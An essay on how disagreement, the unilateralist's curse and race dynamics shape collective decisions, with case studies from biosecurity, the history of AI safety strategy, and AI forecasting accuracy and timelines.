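*Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* reports that teams can benefit when members overrate their own solutions, because they are slower to abandon them. *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* found in a simulation that mixing learning strategies did not by itself bring the expected benefit. Earlier studies may have credited diversity with gains that came from moderate non-conformity. The mixture helped once the group also tolerated failure, so a field may gain little from recruiting unusual thinkers if it drops them after their first disappointing result.

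Smaldino and colleagues list four assumptions that their models share: the problem is defined well enough for people to compare solutions directly; it is too complex for one person to solve alone; people agree on how good each solution is and prefer the best one they know; and people share what they find. Smaldino and colleagues expect exceptions when trial and error is enough or when people's goals conflict.

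Preparing for the new disease is a less well-defined problem. Until researchers know how it spreads, they can't test a good air filter against a good mosquito net to see which saves more lives. They can repeat smaller tests, such as checking whether infected people have more insect bites, and the models apply much better to those. But one such test may provide evidence about all three scenarios. In a bandit problem, trying one option provides no evidence about the others, which is why each needs someone to work on it. If a single study can distinguish between the scenarios, the field needs someone to carry it out, but that person doesn't have to believe in any of them.

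### Different arguments for the same conclusion

A field may also look more diverse than it is. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested this in groups of five AI agents, all running on the same language model. The groups discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons can cure cancer, as if it were settled. After four turns they received a correction, and Arman measured whether they then rejected the claim. The study used 31 claims, with 310 discussions for each arrangement.

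In some groups, whenever the agents' answers became too similar, each agent received a message asking it to find a distinct flaw in the consensus. With gpt-4o-mini, this raised the share of groups that rejected the false claim from 43.9% to 61.6%. Sending the same message at random times raised it to 57.4%, and the difference between the two timings could easily be due to chance. Groups whose agents had permanent roles, such as sceptic or defender of the mainstream view, did worse than ordinary groups, at 35.8%. This fits the idea that disagreement helps when it is temporary but does harm if it is permanent, although the agents with roles also had different instructions.

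The gemini-2.5-flash groups rejected the false claim about as often with the message (26.1%) as without it (27.1%). Their answers became more varied with the message, but mostly in how they defended the claim. For example, one agent would argue that lemons cure cancer by making the body alkaline, and another that they cure it by being acidic. In a sample of replies that followed the message, 94% preserved the false claim in a new form and 2% conceded that it was wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, 24% preserved the claim and 49% conceded.

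Arman tested only two models, both older and smaller than the best available in 2026. The sample had only 160 replies, and one of the tested models, gpt-4o-mini, sorted them. The experiment can't show how often human researchers do the same thing, but it does show that counting different arguments is a poor way to measure diversity. Five researchers who propose five ways the disease could spread through the air may argue fiercely, but none of them is testing whether it spreads through water.

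## Decisions that one member makes for everyone

If the disease spreads through the air, the researchers who made mosquito nets have wasted their own time and materials, but their mistake doesn't make the air filters less effective. These bets are *additive*, meaning that each can fail without damaging the others, and the field gets the sum of the results. The case for dividing a field among scenarios depends on the bets being additive.

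Other bets are *binding*, because one person's choice settles the matter for everyone. If one scientist publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus, colleagues who would have kept it secret no longer can. A country that starts an arms race draws its rivals in. A researcher who wrongly announces on television that the disease is certainly in the water may make the public stop listening to the researchers who suspect air or insects, too.

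Suppose any researcher could release mosquitoes with a *gene drive*, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so that it spreads through the wild population. If insects carry the disease, the release does one unit of good. If they don't, it does one unit of ecological harm. At a 20% chance that insects carry the disease, the release has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so nobody in field one releases the mosquitoes. In field two, twenty people are certain that the release is a good idea, and any one of them can carry it out. The sizes of the camps still match the odds and the average forecast is still 20%, but nobody has to consult that average before releasing the mosquitoes.

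### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each carry out an act alone, and each will do so if they judge it worthwhile. The act then happens whenever the most optimistic of them approves, even if all the others object.

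Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a result that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty laboratories the chance is 88%, and with a hundred it is almost 100%.

Independent errors make a group's average more accurate, but they make a mistaken action more likely when any one member can act alone. If all ten laboratories relied on the same analysis, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 10%. Bostrom and colleagues similarly compare a group's average estimate with its highest one. Suppose each person's estimate of an act's value has a typical error of one unit, following a bell curve. The average of ten estimates is typically off by about 0.3 units, and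 the average of a hundred by 0.1. But the highest of ten is on average 1.5 units too high, and the highest of a hundred is 2.5 units too high.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action, and nobody needs to be overconfident. Real people do seem to be subject to the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People often acted when their own information made the act look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Fear of sole blame for a bad outcome made people less willing to act, but this effect was usually too weak to offset the tendency.

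In one game, a group has to open Box B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens Box A. Only one box contains a reward, and each member gets a private hint of known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a computer model that approximates the data from this game. In the model, members of a group of three need a hint favouring Box B to be at least 76% reliable, on average, before they choose it, close to the best threshold of 75%. In a group of forty, the best threshold is 96%, but members still choose Box B at about 77%.

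### Horsepox from mail-order DNA

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta assembled the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered from a company. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), they wanted to show that this was possible and, in the longer term, to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox, so critics feared the method would help someone recreate smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper before a third published it in January 2018. The next month, Gregory Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

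The synthesis fits this pattern, since one willing team and one willing journal were enough. Better communication might also have prevented it. Seth Lederman, the head of the company that funded the work, told KPBS (2018) that he wouldn't have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known that a natural sample was available. The CDC had one, and Evans had traced it in 2014.

It is less clear whether the team's decision was harmful. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that making such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some people. Bostrom and colleagues give an older example in which the harm is obvious. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and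 their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Journals can refuse a paper only after the work is done, so Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that scientists try to anticipate an experiment's hazards before they begin it.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could do this by sharing their evidence, adjusting their own judgements or leaving the decision to the group.

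The first step is to share evidence, which might have changed Lederman's mind. But people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

People can adjust their judgements without communicating. A laboratory's decision matters only if no other laboratory publishes. If the other nine follow their own judgement and none publishes, they must all think the result is harmful. With even prior odds and judgements that are right 90% of the time, nine opinions against one make the odds about 43 million to one that publishing is a mistake. A laboratory that noticed this would not publish, but a researcher who was certain that publishing was right would do it anyway.

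*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, extends this reasoning. If every laboratory keeps quiet for this reason, their silence no longer reveals what they think, and each has reason to trust its own judgement again. In one stable solution, each laboratory that favours publishing does so only with some probability, which is 26% for the ten laboratories if good and bad results are equally common and equally important. The table compares this solution with other rules.

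| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory follows its own judgement | 65% | practically 0 |
| Each laboratory in favour publishes with a 26% chance | 23% | 7% |
| One appointed laboratory decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must approve | practically 0 | 65% |

Even letting an arbitrary member decide does better overall than having everyone calculate alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest person, to show how little the choice of member matters in their model. A majority vote does far better because it uses all ten judgements. If the laboratories can't hold a vote, each can estimate how the others would vote and publish only if it thinks most of them would approve.

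A group can also create a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

None of these rules requires anyone to give up an unpopular belief. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Members can keep their independent impressions and vote on them, as the quiz teams that ignored their captain did.

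The choice of voters matters too. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means may favour the optimists. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and the moral case for consulting everyone the project would affect, but they leave open who should vote.

### The case for acting alone

The last row of the table shows the reverse of the curse. If all ten laboratories must approve, one cautious laboratory can block a beneficial result, and there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly veto a resolution. If each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a good resolution, 41% of good resolutions would fail. A custom that nobody may act while anyone objects also lets one person's mistake block a good act. Under the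 principle of conformity, people should therefore also be less willing to block an act alone.

A broader objection is that conformity would have suppressed many of history's most useful dissenters. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, answers that people still face strong pressure to conform, and lists Semmelweis among the many people who did good by acting alone.

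How much freedom members should have depends partly on how often the available acts are good. Suppose the ten laboratories must either all follow their own judgement or let one of them decide. If benefits and harms are equally large, following their own judgement is better only when more than 85% of the results are beneficial. This threshold falls to about 36% if the benefits are ten times as large as the harms, and rises to 98% if the harms are ten times as large as the benefits. An honest vote works better than either arrangement, so the objection is stronger against deferring to an existing authority than against voting.

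It also matters whether anyone can stop a bad idea later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considers a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later trials are meant to catch side effects. Armstrong also thinks society gains from entrepreneurs who try ideas that will probably fail.

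Semmelweis's handwashing belongs with these cases, since other clinics could have tried it and stopped if it didn't work. Many useful dissenters made additive bets like this, and the unilateralist's curse gives no reason to discourage them. Ellsberg is a better counterexample because he couldn't take the Pentagon Papers back. But a commenter on the LessWrong post notes that many of the people who kept the secret had been involved in what the papers revealed, so they may not have been judging only by the common good.

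### Starting a race

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three. The danger is smaller when someone can quickly withdraw a faulty product. But anyone can download and run open-weight AI models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no practical way to roll back access to them, although openness also lets more people find their flaws.

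A race to build AI could also harm countries that never chose to join it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China could lead to war or to humans losing control of AI. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the United States should avoid provoking China.

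In most models of technology races, a competitor who fails loses at most what they invested. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which one competitor's failure ruins everyone, and argues that making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anybody. In a simplified example, the first of two countries to deploy an advanced AI wins a prize worth 1, unless the AI causes a catastrophe in which each country loses 20. The chance of catastrophe is 10% whichever country deploys first. Deploying is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, while waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −2. The expected loss from catastrophe is 2 either way, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which choice is better. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0.

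Whether a country should wait depends on how likely its rival is to deploy. If that chance is r, waiting is worth −2r, which is better than the −1.1 from deploying as long as r is below 55%. A government that puts the chance at 30% should wait, but one that is certain its rival is racing will deploy. When several governments could start a race, the one most convinced that a race has already begun may start it.

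Calibration can't solve the whole problem, because even a perfectly calibrated government has the same reason to go first if its rival really is about to deploy. Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs, by making developers liable for the harm they cause or by sharing the winner's prize.

### One decision, one probability

A minister can't divide a single irreversible choice among the camps. Suppose the choice is whether to drain the city's reservoir permanently, which is worthwhile if the chance that water carries the disease is above 10%. The chance is 30%, so the minister should drain it. But field two would vote 70 to 30 against, because everyone in the air and insect camps is certain that the water is safe. Deciding by majority vote prevents the water camp from acting alone, but it ignores the 30% chance that the minister should act on.

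Averaging the camps' forecasts would give 30%, which would lead to the right decision. If the field had split 92/5/3, the average would be 5%, and the minister would leave the reservoir in use. So the minister needs one calibrated probability, whether it comes from a careful adviser, a discussion or a poll checked against past results. The camps can keep disagreeing about their own projects, as long as nobody drains the reservoir or releases the mosquitoes without permission.

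A regulator also has to be the only body that can give permission. If any of ten offices can approve a project, an applicant refused by nine can try the tenth, just as an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws have this weakness when an act affects the whole world, because the country most optimistic about the act is the most likely to allow it.

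## Past consensus errors in AI safety strategy

People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, face choices similar to those of the disease researchers. They don't know when very capable AI will arrive, what form it will take or who will control it, and the best preparations depend on the answers. Several of them now think the field as a whole made some wrong choices, so its record is a rough test of whether disagreement protected it.

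For each alleged mistake, we need to know whether the field really had a consensus, who dissented, and whether their work was useful once opinion turned. We also need to know whether the dissenters had enough people and money to prepare for the consensus being wrong, since a lone dissenter can't do enough work to serve as a hedge.

### What 17 experts called mistakes

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. One question was whether the community had made any big mistakes. McLean asked the experts to answer from their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others.

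| Alleged mistake | Experts who raised it | Contrary view in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 | There was little to experiment on at the time |
| Being too insular | 8 | None reported |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 | They disagreed about whether the message was too extreme or too timid |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 | OpenAI may have done more good than harm |
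| Too little independent thought | 4 | None reported |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 | One expert favoured a pause |
| Underrating policy and the public | 3 | None reported |

These counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview. Three people mentioned policy, but the other fourteen didn't necessarily disagree with them. McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and warns against treating them as a representative sample. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation that many interviewees criticised, so McLean heard little of its side.

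One reader observed that the complaints on the list seem to fall into two opposing groups. In the first, people want the field to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop calling for a pause. In the second, they want it to think more independently, keep its distance from AI companies and do more about policy. The reader guessed that some of these people were complaining about each other.

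If so, the field had at least two camps by 2023, and some of its "consensus errors" were policies that one camp held and the other rejected. But the camps overlap. Adam Gleave, one of the experts, fits the first camp because he disliked long abstract arguments and wanted the field to cooperate with AI ethics researchers. He also wanted more voices independent of corporate interests, a view that belongs to the second camp.

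The complaint about theory is partly a dispute about timing. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early work, arguing that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to test, so theory was the best they could do. He thought the best work had since become empirical. Another reader replied that some experiments could have started years earlier. For example, researchers eventually found ways to beat strong Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses, and they could have tried this soon after a suitable program came out in 2017.

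### Deference after *Superintelligence*

Four of the experts thought too many people in the field adopted the views of a few leaders, including Nick Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had raised the same worry in 2020 while trying to explain how opinion had changed since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to the risk. He was describing effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) concerned with the long-term future. As he remembered it, a few years earlier they had felt that AI was by far the most urgent problem, that human-level AI would probably come soon and that it would arrive suddenly. Some wondered whether a student starting a PhD in machine learning would finish too late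 to help. By 2020 they were less confident of a sudden or very early arrival, and their concerns had become more varied.

Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change, because many arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. He thought people had deferred too much and should have put more effort into criticising the classic arguments in the years after the book came out. They had also often underestimated how uncertain, and how optimistic, prominent members of the community were. If so, deference can make a group more confident than the people it defers to.

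A colleague from the same circles remembered things differently. By the summer of 2017, staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture of the risk. The colleague thought that few people had changed their minds since then, and that newcomers had brought different opinions. The colleague had shared an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong and had never discussed those views with them.

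It is therefore unclear whether there was ever a consensus. There may have been several camps that seldom spoke, along with newcomers who thought everyone agreed. The colleague did confirm that people deferred to others, and recalled long discussions of cryptic second-hand remarks. According to one rumour, "people at OpenAI" expected human-level AI soon, although nobody seemed to know which people or how soon. Someone who heard this from five friends might count it as five pieces of evidence when it was at most one, as can happen in an information cascade.

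People who disagreed with MIRI's approach had resources. By 2016 Paul Christiano was arguing that researchers should try to make ordinary machine learning systems safe, and people who preferred this kind of work could find jobs at universities and AI companies. When powerful language models arrived, the field had people who knew how to experiment on them.

It is harder to say whether their work helped. They helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more likely to do what users want, but it also made them more attractive products, and people in the field still disagree about whether it reduced the risk overall.

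### Pessimism about governance

The neglect of policy looks more like a real consensus. According to McLean, most people in AI safety long considered governance a dead end. They hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and have whoever built the first human-level AI use their solution. Jamie Bernardi, another of the experts, attributed this to mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected motivated reasoning, since technical work was also what these people enjoyed.

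After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a researcher at the company argued that the field's "doomers", who thought catastrophe very likely, had been far too pessimistic about governance. The researcher said that they and others had predicted this mistake and argued about it with leading pessimists beforehand. But the researcher also thought that governments' new interest in regulation could not have come before ChatGPT, because people take the risk seriously only when they take advanced AI seriously.

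Someone who said in 2019 that governments wouldn't regulate advanced AI that year was right, but it was a mistake to assume that this would last and that there was therefore no point in preparing for a change.

A former pessimist replied that it was too early to tell how much pessimism had been justified, since governments might still do something catastrophically counterproductive. Between about 2018 and 2021, they hadn't known of any policies that seemed likely to help. They had been unenthusiastic about effective altruists seeking positions of power without a clear idea of what to do with them, and they still largely stood by that objection. But they admitted they had been wrong to think that no development would alarm many people before it was too late. They also resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works less when he hadn't set out a clear model behind it.

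That last admission suggests that at least some of the pessimism was an error that people picked up from a single source. Each pessimist could have checked the claim against the history of other technologies, but those who took it on trust added no evidence for it.

This exchange also gives some idea of the dissenters' resources. If effective altruists were seeking influence in government before 2022, the minority view had people behind it, and the complaint was that they lacked proposals. A network of officials who know whom to call is useful preparation, but those officials also need specific proposals to advocate.

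Fewer people prepared to win over the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately excluded the public, partly for fear that attention would start a race to build superintelligence. A rally against that race, held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By then, an industry-backed political fund had reported raising more than $75 million. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had themselves turned to public outreach, and they met Senator Bernie Sanders in February.

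The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Transformer illustrates the danger with the Center for AI Safety, which parted with its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction was to burn down the AI labs. He later said he regretted the language. A public campaign can therefore hurt the field's other efforts, because one speaker can damage the credibility that others rely on.

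### Frontier AI bills in Congress

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in Washington opinion on AI to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks, and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state safety laws.

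Advocacy groups were ready to respond. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a letter to Senate leaders with AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which had published McLean's interviews. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, making this the kind of alliance that the field, accused of insularity, had supposedly neglected. The groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

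A day later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

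| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

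The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast an AI company's models gain capabilities. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

The bills overlap with the September letter, most clearly in leaving stronger state laws alone, but that doesn't show that the letter influenced them. Members of Congress had also seen Mythos, and the letter refers to a summer of incidents involving AI agents and to several whistleblowers. Politicians might have written similar bills without any help from the field.

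Still, Hashim and colleagues say that politicians' vague statements turned into concrete bill text within a few months. This would have been harder if nobody had worked out beforehand what an evaluation regime or a licensing rule should contain. So the minority who worked on policy probably provided a useful hedge, although none of the three proposals is law. We can't tell how much sooner such bills would have appeared if more people had joined that minority in 2018. Advocates often can't discuss their part in a political success, which makes their influence even harder to measure.

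### AI companies and a pause

Five of McLean's experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of all three, and the critics fear the companies have sped up AI development and started a race. Daniel Filan compared this to people "super concerned about climate change" founding the three biggest oil companies.

Bernardi thought OpenAI might have been good on balance, because ChatGPT gave the world experience with AI and drew policymakers' attention to it. This makes the dispute about companies hard to separate from the one about governance. If ChatGPT made regulation possible, people who worked on policy benefited from a release that others in the field consider reckless.

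The participants in the governance exchange disagreed about this too. The OpenAI researcher thought the field had been too pessimistic about the company's strategy of releasing models gradually. Another participant suggested that OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until 2023 and released it with the stronger GPT-4. That would have delayed rival companies by a few months, supposedly without reducing the public's alarm. Someone else answered that waiting would have delayed the alarm by just as long.

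Anthropic's supporters also argue that a company at the frontier gains influence in Washington and can use it to press for strong rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill from the company undermines this claim, because the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. The draft is evidence of how Anthropic used its influence on one occasion. It can't settle whether the world would be safer without the company, since other developers might have built similar models with less care.

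The founding of AI companies is a poor test of whether disagreement protects a field from some members' mistakes. If a new company speeds up the race, people who opposed it face the faster race too, and they can't offset the speedup by declining to found companies themselves. They could help only by persuading the founders, restraining the companies later or preparing for the consequences.

Calls to pause AI development remain disputed. Nora Belrose, who opposed them, argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push AI development underground, and make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely once the pause ended. There hasn't been a general pause, so nobody has been able to test these predictions.

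Limits on the growth of AI capabilities have become more politically acceptable, as the SAFE AI Act shows. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. This is evidence that campaigners were right about what the public might accept, but it doesn't address Belrose's objections, which concern the effects of a pause.

### Forecasts on one side of the outcome

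It is easier to establish who was wrong about forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

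| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
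| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most people's. The maths problem in the last row is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

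These forecasters did disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel for which Todd and many of the others made their forecasts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Yet the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were warning about.

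The identity relating a group's error to the spread of its forecasts shows why so much disagreement helped so little. Suppose five people forecast a test score at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, averaging 30%. We measure errors in squared percentage points.

| Actual score | Average member's error | Spread | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 225 | 200 | 25 |
| 90% | 3,800 | 200 | 3,600 |

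When the score is 35%, some members are too high and others too low, so averaging their forecasts removes almost nine tenths of the error. When the score is 90%, every member is too low, even the most optimistic by 40 points, and averaging the same forecasts removes about a twentieth of the error.

More disagreement helps only if it moves the group's average closer to the correct answer. Adding a sixth person who says 100% would reduce the group's error from 3,600 to about 2,340. Adding one who says 0% would also widen the spread, but would raise the error to 4,225.

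The division of effort has the same weakness. If each team prepares for the score it expects, the five teams are preparing for scores between 10% and 50%, and nobody is ready for 90%. The philosopher Toby Ord advises planning for a broad range of arrival dates for transformative AI, but this likewise protects people only if the range includes the actual date.

Forecasts on the other side did exist, but people had reason to discount those from company leaders, because optimism about AI helps them attract investors. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of falling for the companies' hype. The company leaders also had far more money than the typical dissenter, but much of it went into building more capable AI. A well-funded group with the right forecast doesn't provide a hedge if it spends its money bringing the event closer.

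Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. Because of this uncertainty, he often chose a forecast halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. Other forecasters may have done the same. If so, the misses are correlated, and several benchmarks that improved faster than expected may amount to little more than one surprise. This makes Todd's results weaker evidence that forecasters have a lasting bias towards predicting slow progress.

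The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But respondents underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Progress in language models also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

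Some consensus forecasts have been accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI scientists' predictions for 32 milestones with what had happened about six years later, and judged the predictions "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test called Cybench. Most of the forecasters Todd considered were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

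*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, erred mostly in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised this to about 75% in July. But even this scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

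The errors also affect policy. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is as long as the whole period Todd scored. If lawmakers choose such delays using forecasts that underestimate how fast AI is advancing, the rules may take effect after the models they were meant for have been replaced.

### Hindsight and forgotten dissenters

Whether an old strategy looks like an error can depend on when it is judged. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a period when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models and governments met for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The US federal government later opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. The governance pessimists might therefore have seemed wrong in 2023 but wise in 2025. The bills of December 2026 again suggest that they were wrong, but Congress could still reject the bills or pass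 something harmful.

Opinion about timelines has also swung. In 2020 Garfinkel took the retreat from very short timelines as a sign that the earlier views had been mistaken, but he allowed that the newer views might be wrong instead. Todd's results make that possibility look more serious, although they don't vindicate anyone who thought in 2017 that human-level AI would arrive before a new student could finish a PhD.

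It is also easy to remember only the dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose a field has 20 independent minority projects, each with a 10% chance of proving important. There is an 88% chance that at least one will, so a historian can usually find a neglected dissenter who was right, even though 18 of the 20 projects fail on average. The successes may be valuable enough to justify all 20 projects, but they don't show that the field should have believed any particular dissenter, or that the dissenters were right to be confident.

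The record of AI safety is incomplete because we hear from people who say they were right about governance, but less about minority strategies that took years of work and failed. McLean's experts were also naming mistakes in retrospect, and they didn't include people who had left the field in disappointment.

A fairer test would start with a list of every minority strategy people were pursuing in, say, 2018, with its staff and budget, and follow all of them. Garfinkel thought it would be valuable to study how the community's views had changed. He also warned against judging the beliefs by the decisions. So few people worked on AI safety in 2017 that moving money and talent into it may have been right even if the reasons were badly miscalibrated, but he thought the community should be nervous if it had reached the right decision that way.

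## AI timelines: broad views or a spread of specialists

Whether a student should begin a PhD on AI safety in 2026 depends on whether there will be time to use it before AI transforms the world. People in the field call their estimates of how long this will take *timelines*, and often describe one another as having short or long ones. This makes the field look divided into camps, each with its own date. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March, that lasting disagreement among experts should instead leave each person with a wide range of dates, and that the community should plan its work as a single portfolio.

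Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines "transformative" as powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

His main argument is that anyone who is sure of a narrow range of dates must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly, though they do about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

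Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of three experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, is a reasonable choice. This mixture, a linear pool, will be too wide if the three are calibrated and know different things. It may be about right if they are overconfident, and it will be in the wrong place if they share a mistake. So the argument from peers makes a narrow range hard to defend, but it doesn't settle how wide the range should be.

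### What a single year leaves out

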